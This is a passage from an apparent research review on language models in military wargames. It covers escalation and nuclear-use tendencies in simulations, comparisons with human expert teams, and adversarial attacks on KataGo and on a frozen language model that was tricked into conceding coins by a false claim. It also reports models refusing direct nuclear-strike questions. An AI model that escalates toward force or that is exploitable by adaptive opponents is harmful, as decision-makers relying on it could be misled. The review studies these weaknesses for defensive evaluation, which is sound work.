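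The menu of actions could also be responsible for escalation. Listing nuclear use suggests it to a model that might not have raised it, and a short list leaves out most of diplomacy. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to escalation questions and 28 of 72 answers to other questions. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed had a nuclear element, and many were existing options with conditions attached. For 28 of the 40, at least one of the two expert reviewers matched the alternative to the model's usual answer from the original list. Of the remaining 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. So the menu seems to push models towards force, but not by much in this sample. It also can't explain why Payne's models ignored the eight concessions on their menu.

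The experiments with Mistral and with Japanese show that the wording of the prompt changes the results. Wording is less of a rival explanation than the others, because an added sentence must act through some mechanism. It might change the goal the model infers or which part of its training text it draws on.

Finally, the models may recognise that they are in a test or a game. League and Dawson note that people playing wargames are more inclined to act than real leaders are, because nobody dies and doing nothing is dull. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Those refusals suggest that the framing affects at least whether a model takes part. None of these experiments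 varied only the framing, so its effect on escalation is unknown.

### An experiment to separate the causes

As a next step, League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of one model through four forms of the same scenario, combining either a menu of moves or free moves with either set goals or goals that the players choose. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. With 100 games in each form, the experiment could reliably detect a rise in nuclear use from 50 to 70 per cent of games, which ten games per form could not.

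If nuclear use is common with set goals and rare without them, whatever the form of the moves, the objective is the main cause. If it is common with a menu of moves and rare without one, whether or not goals are set, the main cause is the menu. Nuclear use might also appear only when a menu and a set goal occur together, in which case the published experiments have been using the one combination that produces it. If all four versions produce nuclear use at similar rates, the cause probably lies in the model or in something the versions share, such as the scenario text.

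The same design could test other explanations. To test the effect of the scoring rule, researchers could rerun Payne's game without giving territory to the side on the higher rung. To test whether models treat the task as a game, they could describe it as a simulation in half the runs and as live staff work in the rest, though a capable model might recognize that the second description is false.

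Training text is harder to vary, because the companies that make the leading models do not let outsiders retrain them from scratch. Researchers could instead take a downloadable model, train one copy further on histories of crises that ended peacefully and another on the same amount of unrelated text, and put both through the same scenario. If the first copy escalated much less, Panda and Reddie would have the evidence they currently lack that the balance of the text matters, though this wouldn't prove that an excess of Cold War strategy had caused the original behaviour.

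### What a tendency to escalate means for a forecast

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. If so, the experiments are most useful to a staff as information about the model it uses. The staff would then need to know whether it could correct for the model's escalation, as it could for a thermometer that reads five degrees too high.

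Suppose a staff thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will fire on a patrol ship, and it asks a model to play the rival. Assume that the model fires in 90 per cent of the cases in which the real rival would fire and in 60 per cent of the cases in which the rival would not. If the model fires, the probability of an attack rises only to 27 per cent (0.18 out of 0.66). If the model does not fire, the probability falls to about 6 per cent (0.02 out of 0.34). A prediction of restraint from an aggressive model is therefore more informative than a prediction of attack, for much the same reason that a weapon's failure in a simulation that favoured it was more informative than a success.

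To make this correction, the staff needs the 90 and the 60. None of the escalation experiments supplies them, because all used invented crises with no real outcome. They measure how often a model escalates, but not how much more often it escalates when a real government would. A model that escalated in 75 per cent of cases, regardless of the rival, would also look escalatory in these tests, but its forecasts would have no predictive value.

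The two rates would also have to stay the same from one use to the next, and the evidence suggests they may not. Deadlines, added sentences and the language of the reasoning all changed how often the same model escalated, sometimes from rarely to almost always. A correction that a staff worked out for one prompt could be badly wrong for the next, especially in a real crisis, which would probably have a deadline.

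Asking a model to predict the rival instead of playing it may avoid some of this. Payne's tournament recorded both, and a model's play did not always match its forecasts. Claude escalated readily, but its forecasts of its opponents were almost unbiased, averaging 6 points too high. GPT-5.2's forecasts were 43 points too low and Gemini's 55 points too high. GPT-5.2's error looks like projection, since it was the most restrained player in games without a deadline and also predicted restraint from others. With only three models, it's hard to conclude more than that a staff can't assume an aggressive model will forecast aggression.

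With little effort, a staff can request the same forecast with and without a stated objective, from a menu and in free text, and in English and the rival's language, running each version at least five times. If the answers are close, the forecast has passed a minimum test, though all the versions could still be wrong in the same direction. If they range from 17 to 93 per cent, as Sonnet's launch rate did when only the language of the prompt changed, the staff should report that range and should not treat the model's average as a measure of the rival's intentions.

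## Comparisons with human experts and staffs

The escalation experiments had no right answers to check the models' choices against. Researchers can partly make up for this by having people play the same game and comparing the results. If a model plays much as human experts do, a staff has some reason to let it stand in for a human player. The strength of that reason depends on how consistent the experts are and whether they resemble the person the staff wants to predict.

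### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the first detailed comparison of this kind. The published version covers 107 national security experts in 21 teams, and an updated version covers 214 in 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president.

In the first move, boats of China's maritime militia crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan. The team recommends rules for opening fire, including whether to use a new AI-enabled defence system. In the second move, the system has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team recommends a response. Teams can choose several of the 21 actions offered across the two moves. The researchers varied the system's stated accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction to the casualties (a call for calm or a bid to control the sea and air around Taiwan),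 giving eight combinations.

In each simulated game, a single language model read the same briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote out their discussion and then stated the team's decision. Each model played 80 games, ten for each combination. The table shows how many of the 21 actions each model chose about as often as the human teams did, meaning that a statistical test found no difference.

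| Model | Compared with 21 human teams | Compared with 48 human teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 9 |

The models matched the experts on roughly half the actions. Some of these matches are probably real differences that were too small for the test to detect. If half of the 48 human teams choose an action, a model's rate has to differ by about 18 percentage points for the test to be likely to detect a mismatch. With 21 teams, it has to differ by about 24 points.

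Adding more human teams should have exposed more mismatches between the experts and the models, but the number of matches went up. Unless the researchers also changed their analysis, the larger sample must have moved the estimate of what experts do closer to what the models did, so the estimate from the first 21 teams was evidently not very precise.

The count of matches also treats all actions as equally important. A staff that used it to choose among the three simulated players would have picked GPT-3.5, which matched the experts on the most actions but was also the most confrontational. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on nearby Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did, and calling up civilian reserves 52 points more often.

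The models matched the human teams best in which conditions affected their choices. The choices of the human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all changed with China's reaction but not detectably with the system's accuracy or the crew's training. This match helps identify which conditions matter, but it is less useful for forecasting, which requires knowing how likely an action is as well as how much a condition changes that likelihood. If a harsher Chinese reaction raised the chance of an attack from 20 to 30 per cent among people and from 60 to 70 per cent in a model, the effect would be identical, but the model's forecasts would still be 40 points too high.

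### Discussions without disagreement

The simulated players made short statements, mostly one each, and rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to argue. The newer models wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5 but had the same problem.

Real groups do more than add up their members' opinions. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a foreign-policy experiment in which groups at first judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then revised that judgement less after receiving new information. A model that simulates a group by writing six agreeable speeches may not reproduce this reluctance to revise.

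With longer discussions, all the models chose more aggressive actions. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to overshoot it. But longer discussions also made every model choose more actions in total, which took it further from the human average.

Changing the descriptions of the players did not significantly change any model's choices. The researchers varied the players' ages, professions and experience, and then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. For a staff this is perhaps the most worrying result in the study, because the usual way to simulate a particular enemy commander is to describe that commander in the prompt.

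### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, against groups of American graduate students. Its design differs from the earlier study's. The students played four training simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented one country or organisation, and in each round chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

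In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students from 25 per cent (Grok) to 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the range expected from random guessing among three to six options (17 to 33 per cent).

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people share default reactions at the start of a crisis and then update differently. That may be right, but the study's design allows at least two other explanations for the lower agreement in the second round. The wildfire produced the most agreement but had only one round, so its absence from the second would by itself lower the figures. Also, the students chose their second actions after hearing and discussing the results of the first, while the models, according to the printed prompt, had to answer for both rounds in a single reply.

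The study also had only one student group in each role, so we don't know how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. If they would have agreed 40 per cent of the time, then a model's 54 per cent agreement with the students is very good.

Unlike these two studies, the exercise described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) had a model play an enemy against people. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran it in November 2025 with 15 NATO defence attachés and military representatives. An off-the-shelf ChatGPT model played Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN, banned Arctic crude exports, released staged footage and began deniable undersea operations.

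The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of pressure and ambiguity as Russian, but they thought the model too rational. It made no nuclear threats, never did anything disproportionate, and increased its pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which penalised escalation and included little about Putin's personality. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy.

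No human team played Russia for comparison, so the evidence is the judges' opinion that the behaviour was plausible. That is a weak test because real people often do unusual things. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes research on simple economic games in which a randomly chosen answer from a model was, on average, more typical of human answers than a randomly chosen answer from a human. An expert who judges one move at a time may therefore rate a model as very lifelike even though it never makes the strange moves that real commanders sometimes make.

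### Inconsistent answers and too little variety

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used a version of the same Taiwan game without the menu of options. Five models, four of them from OpenAI, wrote recommendations in their own words. The researchers collected 20 answers from each model to an identical prompt, automatically scored how much each pair differed in meaning, and repeated this 20 times.

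Identical texts score 0 on this measure and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the values in between, the researchers altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They counted a score of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning, and all five models' answers met that threshold. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Even at a temperature of zero, rewording the briefing without changing its meaning led to different recommendations.

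Two answers can score high without recommending opposite decisions. Shrivastava and colleagues give as their example a pair of GPT-4 answers that scores 0.73. One answer proposes talks through the UN and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. The other proposes a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline and money for automated defences, and lets crews use flares and other non-lethal means. A president would notice the difference, but both answers avoid lethal force. The experiment also had no human comparison, and 20 expert teams writing freely would presumably differ a good deal too.

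Asking such an inconsistent model the same question 20 times does not simulate a good range of opponents, because the answers do not vary as they would among 20 commanders who each have a settled character. In the Taiwan game, the models' choices varied from run to run but did not depend on whether the players were pacifists or sociopaths.

Suppose a staff thinks an enemy commander is equally likely to be bold, attacking at 90 per cent of opportunities, or cautious, attacking at 10 per cent. A model that simulates the commander as a blend of the two will forecast a 50 per cent chance of attack at the first opportunity, which is correct. If the commander lets that opportunity pass, the commander is probably cautious, and the chance of an attack at the next one falls to 18 per cent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90). A model that keeps using the blend will still forecast 50 per cent, because it does not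 distinguish the two types and so cannot use the commander's behaviour to update its forecast.

The Taiwan game gives some sign of this. Human teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94 per cent of the time, while those that began with de-escalation turned aggressive 65 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o the figures were 100 and 86 per cent, so its first move said less about its second. GPT-4, at 99 and 73 per cent, was closer to the humans. (The coding is loose, since Lamparth and colleagues count gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive.)

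Other research finds that simulated people in general vary too little. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated groups reproduced how cooperation developed over time in human groups, but their members differed from one another less than people do. In economic games, human answers also tend to form several clusters, while a model's usually form one. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) distinguishes simulations that get the average right but the spread too narrow from worse ones that also get the average wrong.

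Even the milder case is dangerous when a staff relies on the model to warn of attack. If one commander in ten would launch a surprise attack but the model always plays one of the other nine, a thousand games will contain no surprise attack, and the staff may conclude that the risk is close to zero.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Newer models might therefore give even less varied responses than the ones Shrivastava and colleagues tested.

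### Staffs that take advice from a model

A staff will often use a model as an adviser, which may change the staff's own behaviour. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two events at the US Army War College in July 2025 that both used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o.

In a game about the Pacific, the organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, as the players realised about 30 minutes into play. One player still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think this anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits later thinking, nearly lost the team the game.

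In the other event, students drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply deferred to it. The lead facilitator thought Taiwan was important, but the scenario did not mention it, and neither the students nor Donovan considered it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about unprecedented situations. One omission by one model is weak evidence for this conclusion, especially since the students also overlooked Taiwan.

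They fairly call their evidence anecdotal, since they report no measurements and no comparison with a team that lacked Donovan. They were also already worried about reliance on AI. A Small Wars Journal (2026) article gives a more positive account of a November 2025 wargame at the Army's staff college, where AI increased the amount of work novice planners completed and led them to apply doctrine more deeply.

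If anchoring is common, it undermines comparisons between people and models. When a staff sees the model's answer before forming its own, its agreement with the model is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

The Air Force has measured plan quality more directly. In one experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though some of the AI plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). In the next experiment, evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026).

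The gap is large, but the conditions favoured the machine. The 97 per cent score came from the best of several tools, and its developers had reformatted all the briefing data for it. The people worked under deliberate stress on problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said that people forgot or misremembered the material and that "the computer does not forget." The score measures whether a plan would work on the information given, not how well the enemy's response was predicted.

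### Can models replace human players?

The Air Force result fits Cohen's point that people forget things, since remembering all 20 pages makes a player better at planning but less like a human commander. Cohen also argues that a model optimizes its output for a set goal, while people treat a game as a test of survival and bring their own interests to it.

The results so far mostly support Cohen's view of current models. The simulated players in the Taiwan game were too agreeable and had no individual character, and Russia in the Svalbard game was too orderly. But these results don't support the stronger claim that models will never do better. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites research in which simulated people closely matched the attitudes and behaviour of real individuals when each simulation drew on a two-hour interview with the person. The imitation drifted when the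 simulations had less background to draw on.

Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that replacing the players with models is a "category error", because a wargame is a way of studying human judgement and much of its value lies in how and why the players decide. They would still use models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, suggest enemy responses to human players and analyse transcripts.

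This seems right for learning about reasoning, since a debrief of six simulated officials who never disagreed would teach very little. But experiments can settle whether a model's games help predict people's choices. If a model reliably matched human teams in scenarios that nobody had used to adjust it, its games would be evidence about those teams, even if it reached its choices by a very different process. Agreement on half of 21 actions in one scenario falls well short of that.

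Advocates of AI wargaming reply that human games are too slow and too few. *Midway to Milliseconds*, from the American AI policy group ARI, argues that the present wargaming system cannot iterate or scale fast enough to prepare leaders for crises that involve AI. Advocates have a point about the number of games, since it took 214 experts to produce 48 human games of the Taiwan crisis, about six for each combination of conditions, while 80 games with a model need only computing time.

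More runs would not remove a model's bias, though. Their best use is probably to try many versions of a scenario cheaply, find the few conditions that seem to matter, and then test those with people. In the Taiwan game, GPT-4 and GPT-4o would have correctly picked out China's reaction. GPT-3.5 would also have picked out crew training, which had no detectable effect on the experts.

The other reply is that researchers can adjust models until their play matches that of humans. The Taiwan game shows how difficult this is in practice. Longer discussions brought two models' aggression into line with the human players' but made the number of actions match less well, and the human results also changed when the sample doubled. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models can reliably stand in for people only where people stay close to textbook rational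 play, which a frightened or humiliated commander may not do.

Calibration also requires data on the people being simulated. A research team can interview American officers for two hours each and have them play dozens of games, but enemy commanders will not take part. The advocates' case is therefore strongest for simulating a staff's own side, which the staff has the least need to simulate.

### From experts to leaders

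The experts in the Taiwan game played American officials, and the sample leaned towards an American perspective. A model that matched them perfectly would imitate American experts well, but that would not show it could play the Chinese leadership, whose moves in the game were scripted.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of human players matters less than one might expect. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a comparison of 162 experimental effects in elites and members of the public. Over 98 per cent went in the same direction in both groups, and almost 90 per cent did not differ in size. But other studies have found relatively large gaps on nuclear issues. The similarities were also found in experiments, where politicians' answers have no real consequences, so they do not establish whether either group resembles leaders in a crisis.

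The uncertainty compounds at each step. Suppose a model picks the same one of two options as the experts 70 per cent of the time, and the experts pick the same option as real leaders 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model will agree with the leaders 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), not much better than a coin toss. Experiments like the Taiwan game can estimate how often models agree with experts. Estimating how often experts agree with leaders requires crises in which leaders faced a choice that experts had already played. A later section compares human wargames with the wars that followed.

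## Tests in which the opponent is allowed to adapt

In the comparisons with human experts, nobody on the other side had studied the model beforehand. An enemy who can buy the same model, or a similar one, may well study it. To test for this, the tester first freezes the forecaster or plan and measures how well it does against ordinary opponents. An opponent then studies it, with a stated budget of time, money and queries. Finally, the tester measures how much worse it does against that opponent. For the staff that always defended the northern bridge, the attacker's chance of success rose from 0.36 to 0.60.

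With two bridges, anyone can find the attacker's best response by comparing a few numbers. In a large game, the tester has to search for it and may miss it, so the measured fall is a lower bound on the true one. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but one attacker's failure to find a weakness with the resources it had doesn't rule one out.

### The attacks on KataGo

The clearest experiment of this kind used the board game Go. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, using computing equal to more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it.

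The attacker could submit any board position to KataGo's neural network and get back the moves it ranked highest, as anyone with a copy of the program could, but it could not read or alter KataGo's internal settings. KataGo stayed the same throughout. The attacker was trained from scratch, first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

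The first attacker needed only 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training budget to win 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, then ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo received no points for the territory containing the stray stones, although human players would normally have agreed to remove them. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

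Researchers trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo, with about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (no lookahead) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

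The last two rows are for KataGo without the patch. Searching more positions per move helped, but not enough. At 4,096 positions per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, so ordinary results would never have identified it as a threat. KataGo also forecasts its own chance of winning. In the games it lost, that forecast was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the ring was captured. Its forecasts were much more accurate in games against itself. This is the closest experimental parallel to the staff's problem, because an opponent made a forecaster with an excellent record almost useless without altering it.

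KataGo had also been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a system is hard to exploit, unless someone was seriously trying to exploit it.

### What happened when the defenders retrained

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The existing attacker soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of games against a retrained KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

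Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was further retraining of the same kind. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The developers then added examples of the newest attacks to the training, but another version of the ring attack still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

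The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round the defender trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. With moderate lookahead, the defender learned to beat the attacker it had just seen more than 95 per cent of the time. But a fresh attacker that had never met the earlier defenders won 81 per cent of games against the final one at 512 positions, with less than 5 per cent of its computing. The defence did achieve something, because the fresh attacker's win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 positions. (The attacker from the last round of the arms race did better with deep lookahead, winning 42 per cent even at 65,536.)

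For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues rebuilt the program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type had caused the weakness. The new version lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack.

A staff whose model failed in an exercise would probably retrain it or rewrite its prompt, then run the same exercise again. In Go, the defenders usually passed this check and still lost to the next attacker. The useful check is a new search for weaknesses, but in the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

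### From Go to war

Go should have been a favourable case for the defender. The rules are fixed, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and KataGo had trained entirely against an opponent playing to win. If high average strength did not protect KataGo from an adaptive attacker, a staff has little reason to assume that it will protect a general-purpose language model.

An attack can also work against systems that the attacker never trained against. The ring attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team then learned the method by studying the attacker's games, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. An enemy might similarly practise on a public model and use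 what it learned against a classified system built on a related one.

The win rates from Go cannot be applied to war. The attackers in Go learned from an enormous number of finished games with clear winners. An enemy can query a copy of the staff's model a million times, but it cannot fight the war repeatedly to learn which deceptions work. It also has to mislead the officers who read the forecast, and they may ignore what the model predicts. However, the defender's task is harder in war than in Go because fixed rules do not limit the attacker's options.

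Go also has no hidden information, whereas war has a great deal. In Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of enemy pieces, the program Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws (Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026)). It learned from 163 million games against itself. The win is the same sort of evidence that KataGo had in its favour before 2022. A champion who plays 20 games is a much weaker test of exploitability than an attacker who trains against a frozen copy of the program.

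### Repeated games between language models

Language models have mostly faced a milder test, in which the opponent reacts during play but has not studied them first. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other 0.

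The 24 players in most of the tournaments were two copies each of ten simple programs and two language models. After each of five phases, the more successful players multiplied and the less successful died out. The chance that a match would end after any given round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. This chance matters because a player can retaliate only if there is another round. Against an opponent who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, steady cooperation scores 3/(1 − δ) on average and steady defection scores 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another round. Cooperation is therefore better only if δ is above one half, which is true when the ending chance is 10 or 25 per cent but not when it is 75.

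When the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 88 per cent, so the two models would have seemed nearly interchangeable. When the chance was 75 per cent, Gemini cooperated 2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 96 per cent. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini did not always overlook the danger, since one of its explanations mentioned the 75 per cent figure and gave building trust as the reason for cooperating anyway.

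The two models' average scores were almost equal, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, and the rules for reproduction magnified small differences, so the extinction is less impressive than it sounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, and all the models are now old. But the change in behaviour is too large to be chance, and it resembles the change that a deadline produced in Payne's nuclear games.

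The player most like an adversary that studies its opponent was a small program that estimated which of four simple strategies it was facing and then played the best response. Despite this very crude model of its opponents, it grew from two copies to seven in the 10 per cent tournament with the newer models, while GPT-4o mini reached three and Gemini stayed at two.

Later experiments suggest that current models are uneven at exploiting opponents. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 found the patterns in simple programs faster than people, but did no better than chance against the most complex program. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) had models play 120 rounds of poker against a flawed opponent, with and without a memory of earlier rounds. Memory raised the best system's total score by about 59 points, with a standard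 error of 29, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's by 41 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 102.

If a staff tests a plan against a language model as the adaptive opponent and the plan survives, the model may simply have been a poor attacker. One model can also exploit another by accident. *When Agents Lie* (2026) mixed models from three developers in groups of five and found that some gained at others' expense from the start because they interpreted public announcements differently. The imbalance remained after ten rounds of play.

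### Training an attacker against a language model

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, came much closer to the KataGo design. In their game, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes a division. They do best overall if they tell the truth and give the coins to whoever values them more.

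Researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained a far smaller model to earn as much as possible against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the larger one's expense. One of its tactics was to claim the coins by asserting that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both exploited models were on a low reasoning setting, so they might have resisted better with more reasoning.

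Piche and colleagues also trained models to cooperate with players that cooperate and punish those that cheat. New attackers trained against these models could not exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. This result is encouraging, but it depends on both players being able to gain from cooperating. The two sides at the river have no such shared gain, because no division of the bridge would satisfy both.

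Cost makes it hard to repeat this with the largest models. In *PokerSkill* (2026), a test of language models at poker, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per hand. At that price a million practice hands would cost $300,000, and a hand of poker is much shorter than a wargame. An enemy government could afford that much practice more easily than a university could.

### Whether a model can be unpredictable

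When two sides have opposing interests, the standard protection is a mixed strategy, which an opponent can study without learning the next move. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether current models can use one. In the test game, Row earns more if the two players' choices match, and Column earns more if they differ. With the smallest stakes, Row earns $20 for either match. Foster then raised Row's prize for one match to $80. In equilibrium, Row should still choose each action half the time, because Column will avoid the expensive match.

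When they reasoned before answering, all six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the action with the raised prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies across all three sizes of stake. This was close to the 96 per cent for human subjects in an earlier study. At those rates and the smallest stakes, a Column player who always chose the other action would earn at least $19.50 on average instead of $15, and Row's earnings would fall from $18.75 to $10.50 or less. In military terms, these models attack where the reward is greatest, so a defender who knows that can wait for them there.

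When both matches gave Row the same payoff, Gemma 4 as Row picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies across the three sizes of stake. Its choices looked random, with each action chosen half the time, only because Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed them. When Foster gave the models a random-number tool, they followed prescribed odds much more closely, but most remained exploitable in the game because they chose poor odds. A staff that wants to choose at random should probably calculate the odds with a separate program and use dice.

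Ordinary matches can miss this kind of weakness. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models each play 5,000 hands of poker against a program close to optimal play. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds (the standard unit of stake) per 100 hands, and GPT-5.3 lost only 16. But the program never adjusts to its opponent, so the score reflects only moves that lose against perfect play. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, and the results will show no weakness. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it held. Provost and colleagues expect such models to be highly exploitable, but they did not train an attacker to test this.

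### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps has started a contest that could test some of this with people. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors can play online against an AI-controlled enemy in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The games use Command Professional Edition, a commercial simulation of modern combat. Play was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and the organisers had published no results by 5 December 2026.

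The company Strategy Robot built the AI, which uses computational game theory to generate and adjust its plans during play. The Marine Corps describes it as "not a scripted computer opponent". A language model appears only in a separate tool that helps the human players review their games. The tournament is therefore evidence about AI opponents in general, and only indirectly about language models.

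If the AI wins most of its games, that will show that it beats people who have had little time to study it, as KataGo did for years. The trend over the four months would be more informative. If human results improved against an unchanged AI, that would suggest players were learning its habits. A single trick that works repeatedly would matter more than the overall score. The organisers could make the test much stronger by freezing the AI, letting people replay the same scenario and sharing the record of every human win. Marine Corps University, which hosts the contest, already runs a human tournament in which players play each scenario from both sides at once. Doing the same here would help separate a weak player from a weak position.

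### The double-oracle procedure

The tests so far look for weaknesses in a plan that already exists. The double-oracle procedure, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, builds the search into the planning. It starts with a small game in which each side has a few plans, solves it, adds each side's best response to the solution, and repeats until neither side can improve. (An "oracle" here is any method of finding a best response.)

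Suppose the river also has a ford, where an attack succeeds with probability 0.54 if the ford is undefended and 0.06 if the brigade defends it. The probabilities for the bridges are still 0.9 undefended and 0.3 defended in the north, and 0.6 undefended and 0.2 defended in the south.

1. The defenders start with one plan, defending the north, and the attacker with one plan, attacking the north. The attack succeeds with probability 0.30.
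2. The attacker's best response to a northern defence is to go south, for 0.60. The procedure adds that plan. The defenders already have their best response.
3. In the new game the attacker goes south. The defenders' best response is to defend the south, so the procedure adds that.
4. Each side now has two plans, and the solution is the earlier one: the defenders draw lots with a 0.7 chance of north, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.48. But an attack at the ford would succeed with probability 0.54, so the procedure adds it.
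5. The attacker now always uses the ford. The defenders' best response is to defend it, and the procedure adds that plan too.
6. In the solution to this game, the defenders draw from twelve lots, eight for north, three for south and one for the ford. Every attack succeeds with probability 0.50. Neither side has a better response, and the procedure stops.

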